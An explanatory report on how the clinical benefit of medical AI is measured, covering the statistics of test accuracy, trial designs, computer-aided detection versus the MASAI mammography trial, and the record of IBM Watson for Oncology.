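# Promised and Delivered Clinical Impact of AI in Healthcare, and the Evidence on Hype Cycles

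## How the benefit of a medical AI system is measured

There is far more evidence that medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems are accurate than that patients do better when doctors use them. These systems include software that looks for cancer on mammograms, alerts that warn hospital staff of a deteriorating patient, programs that write up a consultation from a recording, and chatbots that answer medical questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They traced trials through links in the FDA's summaries and searched the literature by device name. This method can miss trials, but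 hardly enough to explain so low a count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI, also concludes that strong model performance has not consistently led to clinical impact.

Clinical impact is a measured change in care, or in patients' health, caused by using a system. Accuracy on test data is a different quantity, and many other things have to go right before it leads to clinical impact.

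### From a model to a benefit

Developers first measure a model's accuracy on stored data. They take old scans, heart tracings or hospital records with known answers, train the model on some of them and test it on the rest. At this stage, no doctor sees the output and no patient's treatment changes. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of nine AI tools in live use, that such work can show that a signal exists but not that a doctor who sees it will act differently. Often the stored data do not come from patients. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which nearly half used exam-style questions and 5% used real patient data.

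External validation tests a model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it. Performance often drops because the new hospital has different scanners, patients and habits of ordering blood tests. A well-known example is the model sold by the health-records company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

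The output of a model that passes this test still has to reach someone who can act on it. In the studies that Taj and colleagues reviewed, the output went to nurses in a remote monitoring centre, pharmacists, the doctor in charge or a shared screen in the emergency department. One sepsis alert went to emergency nurses, and patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse acknowledged the alert and intended to notify the physician immediately.

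Clinicians may also read the output and make the same decision they would have made without it. In one trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of them had access to the language model GPT-4. These physicians used it, but their diagnostic reasoning scores were about the same as the others'. Sometimes the output makes the decision worse. Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations whose errors they could have detected, and did worse than they would have done without AI.

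Finally, a better decision may not improve the patient's health. Taj and colleagues describe a Taiwanese trial with 13,631 hospital patients, in which software read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of a weakly pumping heart and alerted the doctor in charge. Doctors called in cardiologists more often for high-risk patients, and new diagnoses of the condition rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients. Deaths within 30 days hardly differed, at 4.3% with the alerts and 4.5% without. Thirty days is a short time for heart treatment to show a benefit, and the reviewers rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because its registered main outcome had changed. Another Taiwanese trial did find fewer deaths. Researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients to usual care or to a group whose doctors received a warning when an ECG model predicted a high risk of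 death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the warning group died, against 4.3% under usual care.

Radiologists have a formal version of this sequence, which Fryback and Thornbury drew up for imaging in 1991. Its six levels are technical performance, diagnostic accuracy, the radiologist's judgement, the choice of treatment, the patient's health and the cost to society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) used these levels in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* to sort the published evidence on 173 European products, and 57% of the newer papers dealt with diagnostic accuracy. The 2024 framework *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, local efficacy, because a result from one hospital may not hold at another.

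### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag. A doctor who sees an alert wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill, which neither figure gives. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is.

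Take 10,000 patients, of whom 1% have a disease, and a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test catches 90 of the 100 ill patients. It also flags a tenth of the 9,900 healthy ones, and since there are so many of them, the false alarms swamp the true ones. The PPV is 90 divided by 1,080, or about 8%. In general:

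PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill, the same test has a PPV of 50%. Developers often build and test models on collections with many ill patients in them, and a model that looked dependable there can produce mostly false alarms in general practice or screening. The test is still useful for ruling the disease out: only 10 of the 8,920 people it left alone were ill.

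Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a model with a high AUROC can still have a low PPV (positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct) when few patients are ill. COMPOSER, a sepsis model at a Californian hospital system, had an AUROC of about 0.94, yet four out of five of its alerts were false. Nurses may have tolerated this because each received fewer than two alerts a month. The burden of false alarms depends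 on how many there are and what staff must do about each one.

### Process, surrogate and patient outcomes

A process outcome measures what clinicians do or how fast they do it, such as the time to antibiotics or the minutes a doctor spends on notes. A patient outcome measures what happens to patients, such as death, complications, symptoms, or readmission to hospital. Surrogate outcomes, such as the number of cancers or polyps found, fall between the two, and researchers assume they will predict a patient outcome. Finding more cancers usually helps, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient, and finding those leads to treatment without benefit.

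Researchers differ on which measures count as patient outcomes. Taj and colleagues list length of hospital stay among the outcomes that matter to patients, whereas Abulibdeh and colleagues treat it as a process measure unless it is directly linked to a clinical event, and count diagnostic accuracy as a surrogate. A claim that a tool "improves outcomes" can therefore be based on any of these measures.

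Process outcomes are quicker and cheaper to study. They change within hours and every patient provides data, while deaths are rare enough that a trial needs thousands of patients to detect a change. Taj and colleagues found improved processes in nearly all of their nine studies. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those four did not assign patients randomly.

The same effect can be reported as an absolute or a relative reduction. In the Taiwanese trial of death warnings, mortality fell from 4.3% to 3.6%. The absolute reduction is 0.7 percentage points, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients, and the relative reduction is 16%. Both are correct, but the relative figure sounds larger. Trials that follow patients over time often report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Researchers give such estimates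 with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. In the trial of alerts for weak hearts, the hazard ratio for death was 1.00 with an interval from 0.84 to 1.17, so the data fit anything from about a sixth fewer deaths to a sixth more. A result of "no significant difference" from a trial like that does not settle whether the alerts affect mortality. A non-inferiority trial tests the narrower question of whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers set in advance.

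### Study designs

Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in February and fewer patients with sepsis die that summer. A before-and-after study compares the two periods, so it also attributes to the alert the effects of anything else that changed, such as a new protocol, extra nurses or the end of the influenza season. The alert can also prompt doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved. Using earlier trends to model what would have happened without the alert helps, but the study still has no comparison group from the same months.

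A cohort study compares patients who did and did not receive something, without assigning anyone to either group. The groups usually differ from the start. One study in the review by Taj and colleagues compared patients whose sepsis alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Quick confirmation may reflect an obvious case or a well-staffed shift, either of which could improve survival regardless of the software, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias serious. Another study compared hospitals that had already switched on a deterioration alert with hospitals in the same network that were still waiting for it. That comparison is fairer, unless the hospitals that went first were also better organised.

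A randomised controlled trial (RCT) removes this problem by using chance to decide which patients receive care with the tool. In an individually randomised trial, each patient is assigned separately, so the groups resemble each other on average, even in ways that nobody measured. With software, however, the same doctor may treat patients in both groups and apply what they learned from the tool to patients treated without it, which makes the tool's effect look smaller than it is.

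A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole clinics, teams or shifts rather than individual patients. An American trial of an ECG model for detecting weak hearts randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. This design keeps the groups separate, but it needs more patients because those at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Clinicians also know which group they are in when they decide whom to test, so they may test different people. In a stepped-wedge trial, a variant of this design, every cluster eventually gets the tool, in random order.

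Even a randomised trial can mislead if researchers count only those who used the tool. Staff may ignore an alert or leave a device unused, and those who do use the tool are rarely typical. Suppose researchers give a tool that has no effect to 100 clinics of equal size and compare them with 100 clinics without it. The 40 keenest clinics use the tool, and they have always found 16 cases per 1,000 patients. The other 60 don't use it and find 6 per 1,000. Together the 100 clinics find 10 per 1,000, the same as the control group. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as they were randomised, whether or not anyone used the tool, so it correctly shows no benefit. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the trial plan, so it would compare 16 with 10 and show a 60% gain from a tool that does nothing. Per-protocol results can suggest what a tool might do where staff are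 willing to use it, but a health service that is about to buy one for all its clinics needs the intention-to-treat result.

### How AI devices reach the market

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Laboratory and software tests can be enough, manufacturers usually run no new trial, and the FDA usually decides within 90 days. The predicate may itself have been cleared this way, and Abulibdeh and colleagues object that gaps in evidence therefore pass from one device to the next. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*,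 the FDA defends the route as a thorough review in proportion to risk and reports that fewer than 2% of these devices a year undergo a serious or moderately serious recall. High-risk devices need premarket approval, with independent proof of safety and effectiveness, and a route called De Novo serves lower-risk devices that have no predicate. The European Union requires a CE mark, for which manufacturers must supply clinical evidence and monitor the product, but Antonissen and colleagues note that this evidence is not public. The FDA generally exempts the lowest-risk devices from review, and a 2016 US law took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, explains that software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify for this exclusion. The CITI Program, a training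 provider, adds that excluded software must support the clinician's decision without driving it and let the clinician understand the reasons for its advice.

### The hype cycle

The hype cycle is a claim about how expectations of a new technology change over time. The consultancy Gartner has published it as a curve since 1995. As a technology attracts attention, expectations climb to a peak that it cannot yet justify. When results disappoint, expectations collapse into what Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment. Users who persist learn where the technology works, and expectations recover to a realistic level below the peak, at which the technology comes into ordinary use. Each year Gartner places individual technologies on the curve and estimates how long each will take to reach that last stage.

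## Mammography: from computer-aided detection to the MASAI trial

Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular mammograms (breast X-rays) to find cancers before they cause symptoms. Only about five women in a thousand turn out to have cancer at any one screening. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time on normal breasts, and they still overlook some tumours. Clinics have adopted two waves of software to help radiologists. American clinics took up the first, computer-aided detection (CAD), in the 2000s, but a large study of ordinary practice later found no benefit. The second uses deep learning, in which software learns to recognise cancer from large numbers of labelled images. Swedish researchers tested it on more than 100,000 women in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence).

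### Computer-aided detection

CAD software searched a mammogram for possible signs of cancer, such as faint specks of calcium, and marked them on the image. The radiologist looked at each mark and decided whether the woman needed further tests. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Supporters expected the marks to draw attention to subtle cancers that a radiologist would otherwise miss, and the most optimistic expected sensitivity to rise by 20%. Radiologists working without CAD find four or five cancers for every 1,000 women screened, so a gain of that size would mean finding about one more.

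Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, looked for this gain in ordinary American practice. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read them between 2003 and 2009. The researchers used cancer registries to identify diagnoses in the year after each mammogram. They adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity and time since their last mammogram, among other things.

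| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Women recalled for tests, per 100 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

The only statistically significant difference among these was in cancers in situ, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules of the breast and may never do so. The confidence interval for overall detection ran from 16% lower to 15% higher with CAD, which excludes the hoped-for 20% increase. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow for a learning period, did not change the result.

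For the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this finding because it came from a subgroup. The study was also not randomized, and radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images. But that bias would have to be large and nearly equal to the true benefit to hide a 20% gain so completely.

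Earlier studies had looked much better because many of them took place in laboratories. Researchers ran the software on selected mammograms, often with a far higher share of cancers than in routine screening, and counted how many cancers it marked. In a clinic, a radiologist also has to dismiss the false marks while still acting on the useful ones. Lehman and colleagues calculated that if CAD did reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, it would also put between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms.

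In other studies, radiologists recorded a reading without CAD and then immediately a second one with it. This design counts the cancers that the marks add, but not those that a radiologist overlooks because the software left them unmarked, since the radiologist has already searched the image unaided. In one large reader study, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. A 2008 analysis that pooled ten studies of CAD in screening found more recalls with CAD but no significant gain in cancers detected.

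Approval alone did not make CAD routine. Three years later, radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of the screening mammograms of Medicare patients. In the registries that Lehman and colleagues used, 83% of screening mammograms in 2012 were digital images read with CAD. Clinics were replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made the software easier to run, so payment may not explain the whole rise. Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Lehman and colleagues questioned the policy of charging for a technology with "no established benefits to women".

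### How the MASAI trial worked

Most European programmes instead guard against missed cancers by having two radiologists read every mammogram. Pooled studies suggest that the second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, however, so the second reading is hard to staff. MASAI tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the trial's first results, from 80,033 women, and described the method in detail.

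Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women attended screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 of them opted out of the trial. After their mammograms, a computer randomly assigned the remaining 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported reading used Transpara version 1.7.0, which the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical had developed with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

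Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas, and radiologists read these images first without the marks and then with them. The software flagged the riskiest 1% separately, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues. They knew which group's images they were reading, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

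The score separated the women sharply, as the AI group's figures from the first report show.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 72.3 |

In the lowest risk band, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found. The 490 examinations that the AI flagged as riskiest contained 136 cancers, more than half of those found in the AI group. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women flagged as riskiest, so they were not simply following the software.

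### Reading work and cancers found

The screening results for all the women come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last row's figures for interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, come from *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University's announcement of the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
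|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings, including those at the meetings about difficult cases, fell by 44%. Nobody timed the readings, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women that one radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour would have needed 4.6 fewer months to read the AI group's examinations than the control group's.

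Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group. The increase was 29%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI group had 83 more recalls, but only seven more false alarms. The analysis was close to strict intention-to-treat. It included 342 women in the AI group whose images the software had failed to process, and excluded only 19 women in all, most of whom had not completed the examination or turned out to have lymphoma rather than breast cancer.

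### Whether AI reduced interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not find them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some are new and grow fast, and radiologists overlooked others. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, so their rate is a better surrogate for deaths than the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two radiologists, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

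MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. The researchers would accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading, or about 19 extra cancers in the AI group. They were willing to risk this small loss because the method would save so much work. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.2, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

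Passing that test does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper that otherwise welcomes the method, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. Much of the publicity left this out. The headline of ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a 12% reduction without mentioning that it could be due to chance, and Live Science's *A second set of eyes* reported that AI had for the first time improved the outcomes of patients with breast cancer.

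A real reduction is still plausible. In about 20% to 30% of interval cancers, the last screening mammogram before diagnosis shows highly suspicious signs when researchers review it, so better reading should prevent some of these cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). However, these counts overlap because they classify the same 82 and 93 cancers in different ways, and Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively. At these interval cancer rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have a good chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

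Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), a statistically significant difference. They calculated sensitivity as the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that radiologists found at screening. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found, and sensitivity would have risen just as much if some of those cancers were harmless.

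MASAI cannot show whether AI saves lives, because breast cancer deaths usually come years after diagnosis and the researchers followed the women for two years. The trial is also too small. In Britain, screening just over two million women a year prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. That is roughly one death prevented for every 1,600 women screened, or 33 in a group the size of one arm of MASAI. Screening as a whole prevents those 33 deaths, and AI could add only a fraction of that number.

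The number of large tumours is a better guide to future deaths than the total number of cancers. There were 82 large tumours with AI and 96 without, including those found at screening and between screenings. This difference favours AI but is within the range of chance.

### Objections and replies

Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman. After the 2023 results, Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening in London, praised the quality of the study but raised this possibility about the rise in cancers in situ from 38 to 60 (Human Progress, *AI use in breast cancer screening as good as two radiologists*). The full data partly address his concern. Hernström and colleagues found three low-grade ductal cancers in situ, the grade most likely to be harmless, in each group. Of the 21 extra ductal cancers in situ, 12 were high-grade and nine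 were intermediate. The researchers also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and six without.

The reply is weaker for invasive cancers. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers in the AI group, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. After two years the AI group also had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment had made the two groups alike at the start. Radiologists may have found those cancers early, in which case the AI group should have fewer at later screenings. If it does not, at least some of the 65 were overdiagnosed. In interviews for *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), the American radiologists Wendie Berg and Stamatia Destounis pointed out that MASAI covered only one screening round and that nobody knows whether the benefits will last. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that radiologists could come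 to rely too heavily on the software.

MASAI also took place in one country with one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and a single hospital unit did all the reading. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez added that the readers were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might do worse. Berg replies that other researchers have validated Transpara on many populations and types of equipment. But those studies measure accuracy, not what happens when radiologists use the software.

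The product has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Lång's team has kept the trial's mammograms so that it can test later versions on them.

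MASAI's results are hard to apply to the United States mainly because the trial's comparison was with two radiologists. American clinics normally use one, so they have no second reading to save. MASAI also does not show what the software adds to a single radiologist, the setting in which CAD had disappointing results. Amy Patel, another radiologist whom Hall interviewed, called for American trials with single readers. Berg added that no American insurer reimburses AI reading, so health systems have to decide whether to pay for it themselves. CAD, by contrast, was reimbursed after 2002.

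### Other studies and the decisions of screening programmes

Other studies also found that AI can take over some of the reading, but it did not always find many more cancers. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared different combinations of readers on the same mammograms. One radiologist with AI did as well as two radiologists and raised fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. Cancer detection rose by only 4% to 5% in that study and in a smaller Hungarian one. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software and from showing radiologists the AI's score and marks while they read. In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, detection was 8.1 per 1,000, up from 5.7 among earlier patients, but two radiologists still read every image and recalls also rose.

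The European panel cites two further non-randomised studies, in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Across the studies, the gains in detection vary several-fold. The reduction in workload is easier to reproduce because it depends mainly on the rule for how many radiologists read each image.

Some screening programmes have adopted AI before all the questions about it have been answered. By early 2026, many Swedish regions had begun to use AI-supported reading, according to Lund University, and Farrant (2026) reported in *AI may help detect aggressive breast cancers earlier, researchers say* that parts of Denmark were introducing it too. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, considers adoption easy because it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. Olga Oikonomidou, a breast cancer researcher in Edinburgh, told Farrant that AI systems differ widely and need to be tested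 as rigorously as medicines.

Britain is running its own trial before deciding whether to change its screening practice. On 23 November 2026, researchers from Cambridge and Warwick launched EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will test at 30 sites whether AI can replace one of the two readers for women aged 50 to 71. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and the National Health Service will change its practice only if the AI method proves as safe and effective as the present one (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

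### What changed between the two waves

The newer software improved on CAD. CAD would have put two to four false marks on the average woman's mammograms, while Transpara in MASAI could mark only examinations in the three highest risk bands. Transpara also gave radiologists a score for the whole examination, which showed them which women were likely to have cancer, and more than a quarter of the women in the top 1% had it. The newer software may still share one weakness with CAD. Lång and colleagues suspect that it is oversensitive to calcium specks, a typical sign of cancer in situ. Cancer in situ was the only kind that radiologists found more often with CAD.

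The software was also used differently. American clinics added CAD without otherwise changing how mammograms were read, so it gave radiologists more to look at and could help only by revealing cancers they had missed. In MASAI, the AI score determined how many radiologists read each image, so the method could save work even if it found no additional cancers. That saving depended on double reading, so it does not automatically carry over to countries without it.

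The order of evidence and adoption changed too. CAD went from approval to payment to use on most American mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues published their study 13 years after payment rose. In 2008 a team including the radiologist Fiona Gilbert, who now co-leads EDITH, published a randomised European trial comparing one reader using CAD with two readers without it. By then most Medicare mammograms already went through CAD, and the trial did not test the American practice of adding CAD to a single reader.

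The *Lancet* commentary on the MASAI results, *AI for enhancing efficiency and effectiveness of population breast cancer screening* (2026), contrasts the newer research with CAD's disappointing record. Researchers first tested deep learning on selected images, then on the stored mammograms of ordinary screening populations, and then in a randomised trial. But Hernström and colleagues noted in February 2025 that some screening programmes were already using AI, a year before MASAI's result for interval cancers was known.

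## IBM Watson for Oncology

From the mid-2010s, IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, without running a clinical trial of it. By contrast, the MASAI trial was already under way when Swedish regions began to adopt AI for mammography. Most research on Watson for Oncology measured how often its recommendations matched those of doctors, which cannot show whether patients did better.

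### What IBM promised

Watson began as a question-answering system that IBM built for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat the best human players in February 2011. The next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses in the "rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia". Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson*, reports that Watson's lead scientist was urging caution inside the company.

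Cancer soon became Watson's main medical target. In March 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to build a tool together. In their press release, preserved as BioSpace's *IBM Corporation Watson Computer to Assist Oncologists* (2012), they promised to "help doctors everywhere create individualized cancer diagnostic and treatment recommendations".

The partners announced their first commercial product in February 2013. According to their release, *IBM Watson Hard At Work* (Memorial Sloan Kettering, 2013), Watson had taken in two million pages of cancer research and could search 1.5 million patient records for treatment options "in a matter of seconds". The release ended with the usual legal warning against "undue reliance" on its predictions. That October, MD Anderson (2013), a cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission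 to eradicate cancer".

### How the product worked

A nurse typed in the patient's details, or the hospital linked Watson to its electronic records. Watson then sorted the possible treatments into three groups: recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). It also showed published studies supporting each option. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

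A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, republished in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. IBM's publicity had suggested that Watson worked out the best treatments from masses of data, but it applied what specialists had told it, like the expert systems of earlier decades. It searched the medical literature only for background reading to accompany recommendations that the doctors had already trained it to make.

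The reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer, in which three specialists worked with five IBM engineers to decide which colour each treatment should have for each type of patient. The specialists had hardly any evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but they still had to choose. In later sessions the doctors would add real cases from their hospital, but Watson would learn only which treatments the doctors preferred, not which patients had survived longer.

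Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that experience with thousands of patients is the next best thing to a randomised trial, and that doctors who rarely see a given cancer should be able to draw on it. His argument is reasonable, but many buyers thought they were getting something else. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, said that the amount of data removed any bias. IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

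Training by hand was also slow. After nearly six years, Watson covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that the treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, and that Watson could not change nearly that fast.

### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson was building a separate system on Watson, the Oncology Expert Advisor, to read patients' records, suggest treatments and match patients to clinical trials, starting with leukaemia. The University of Texas, which runs the hospital, later audited the project. *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that the audit found the hospital had spent $62.1 million since the first contract in June 2012 without putting the system into clinical use or piloting it elsewhere. IBM received $39 million of this for work originally contracted at $2.4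 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017).

Much of the audit concerned how the hospital had bought the system. Engadget (2017) reported that some payments to IBM fell just below the level that required the board's approval. The hospital also paid out of donations it had not yet received, and the payments did not depend on results. The project also had technical problems. The team switched from leukaemia to lung cancer partway through, and when MD Anderson changed its medical records software, nobody updated the Expert Advisor to work with it, which left the system with old data.

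The auditors stressed that they offered no opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities". IBM made the same point in its defence, called the project a success and said that the hospital could probably have deployed the system. An IBM spokesperson told the trade publication BioWorld that the system had reached almost 90% accuracy. The audit is therefore good evidence that the project was badly run, but it reveals little about the quality of the software.

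Lynda Chin, who led the project and left before it collapsed, told STAT about more basic obstacles. Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand, and getting Watson to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which drug, and she had no way to pool records from many hospitals. The commentator Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, mostly blames poor leadership and doubts that other hospitals would ever have uploaded confidential records to MD Anderson's system. Dinsmore also says IBM ended the partnership in September 2016, while STAT reported that the hospital cancelled it.

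### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation of Watson for Oncology, this time using IBM slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of Watson Health, had presented in June and July 2017. The slides recorded "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified. They attributed the errors to Watson's training, in which doctors used "synthetic" cases, meaning invented patients, and the recommendations for each type of cancer came from a few specialists, according to AI Incident Database's copy of the article, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

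Using invented cases can be reasonable, because old records reflect treatments that doctors have since abandoned and some kinds of real cases are rare. But IBM had told customers that Watson's advice drew on real patient data, and a handful of invented cases cannot cover the combinations of illness found in real patients.

One slide described a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, which carries the strongest type of US safety warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. Gizmodo reported that a spokesperson for Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this was part of system testing and not advice about a real patient. Another slide quoted a doctor at Jupiter, who told IBM that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and that "We can't use it for most cases." These details come from Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s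 Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

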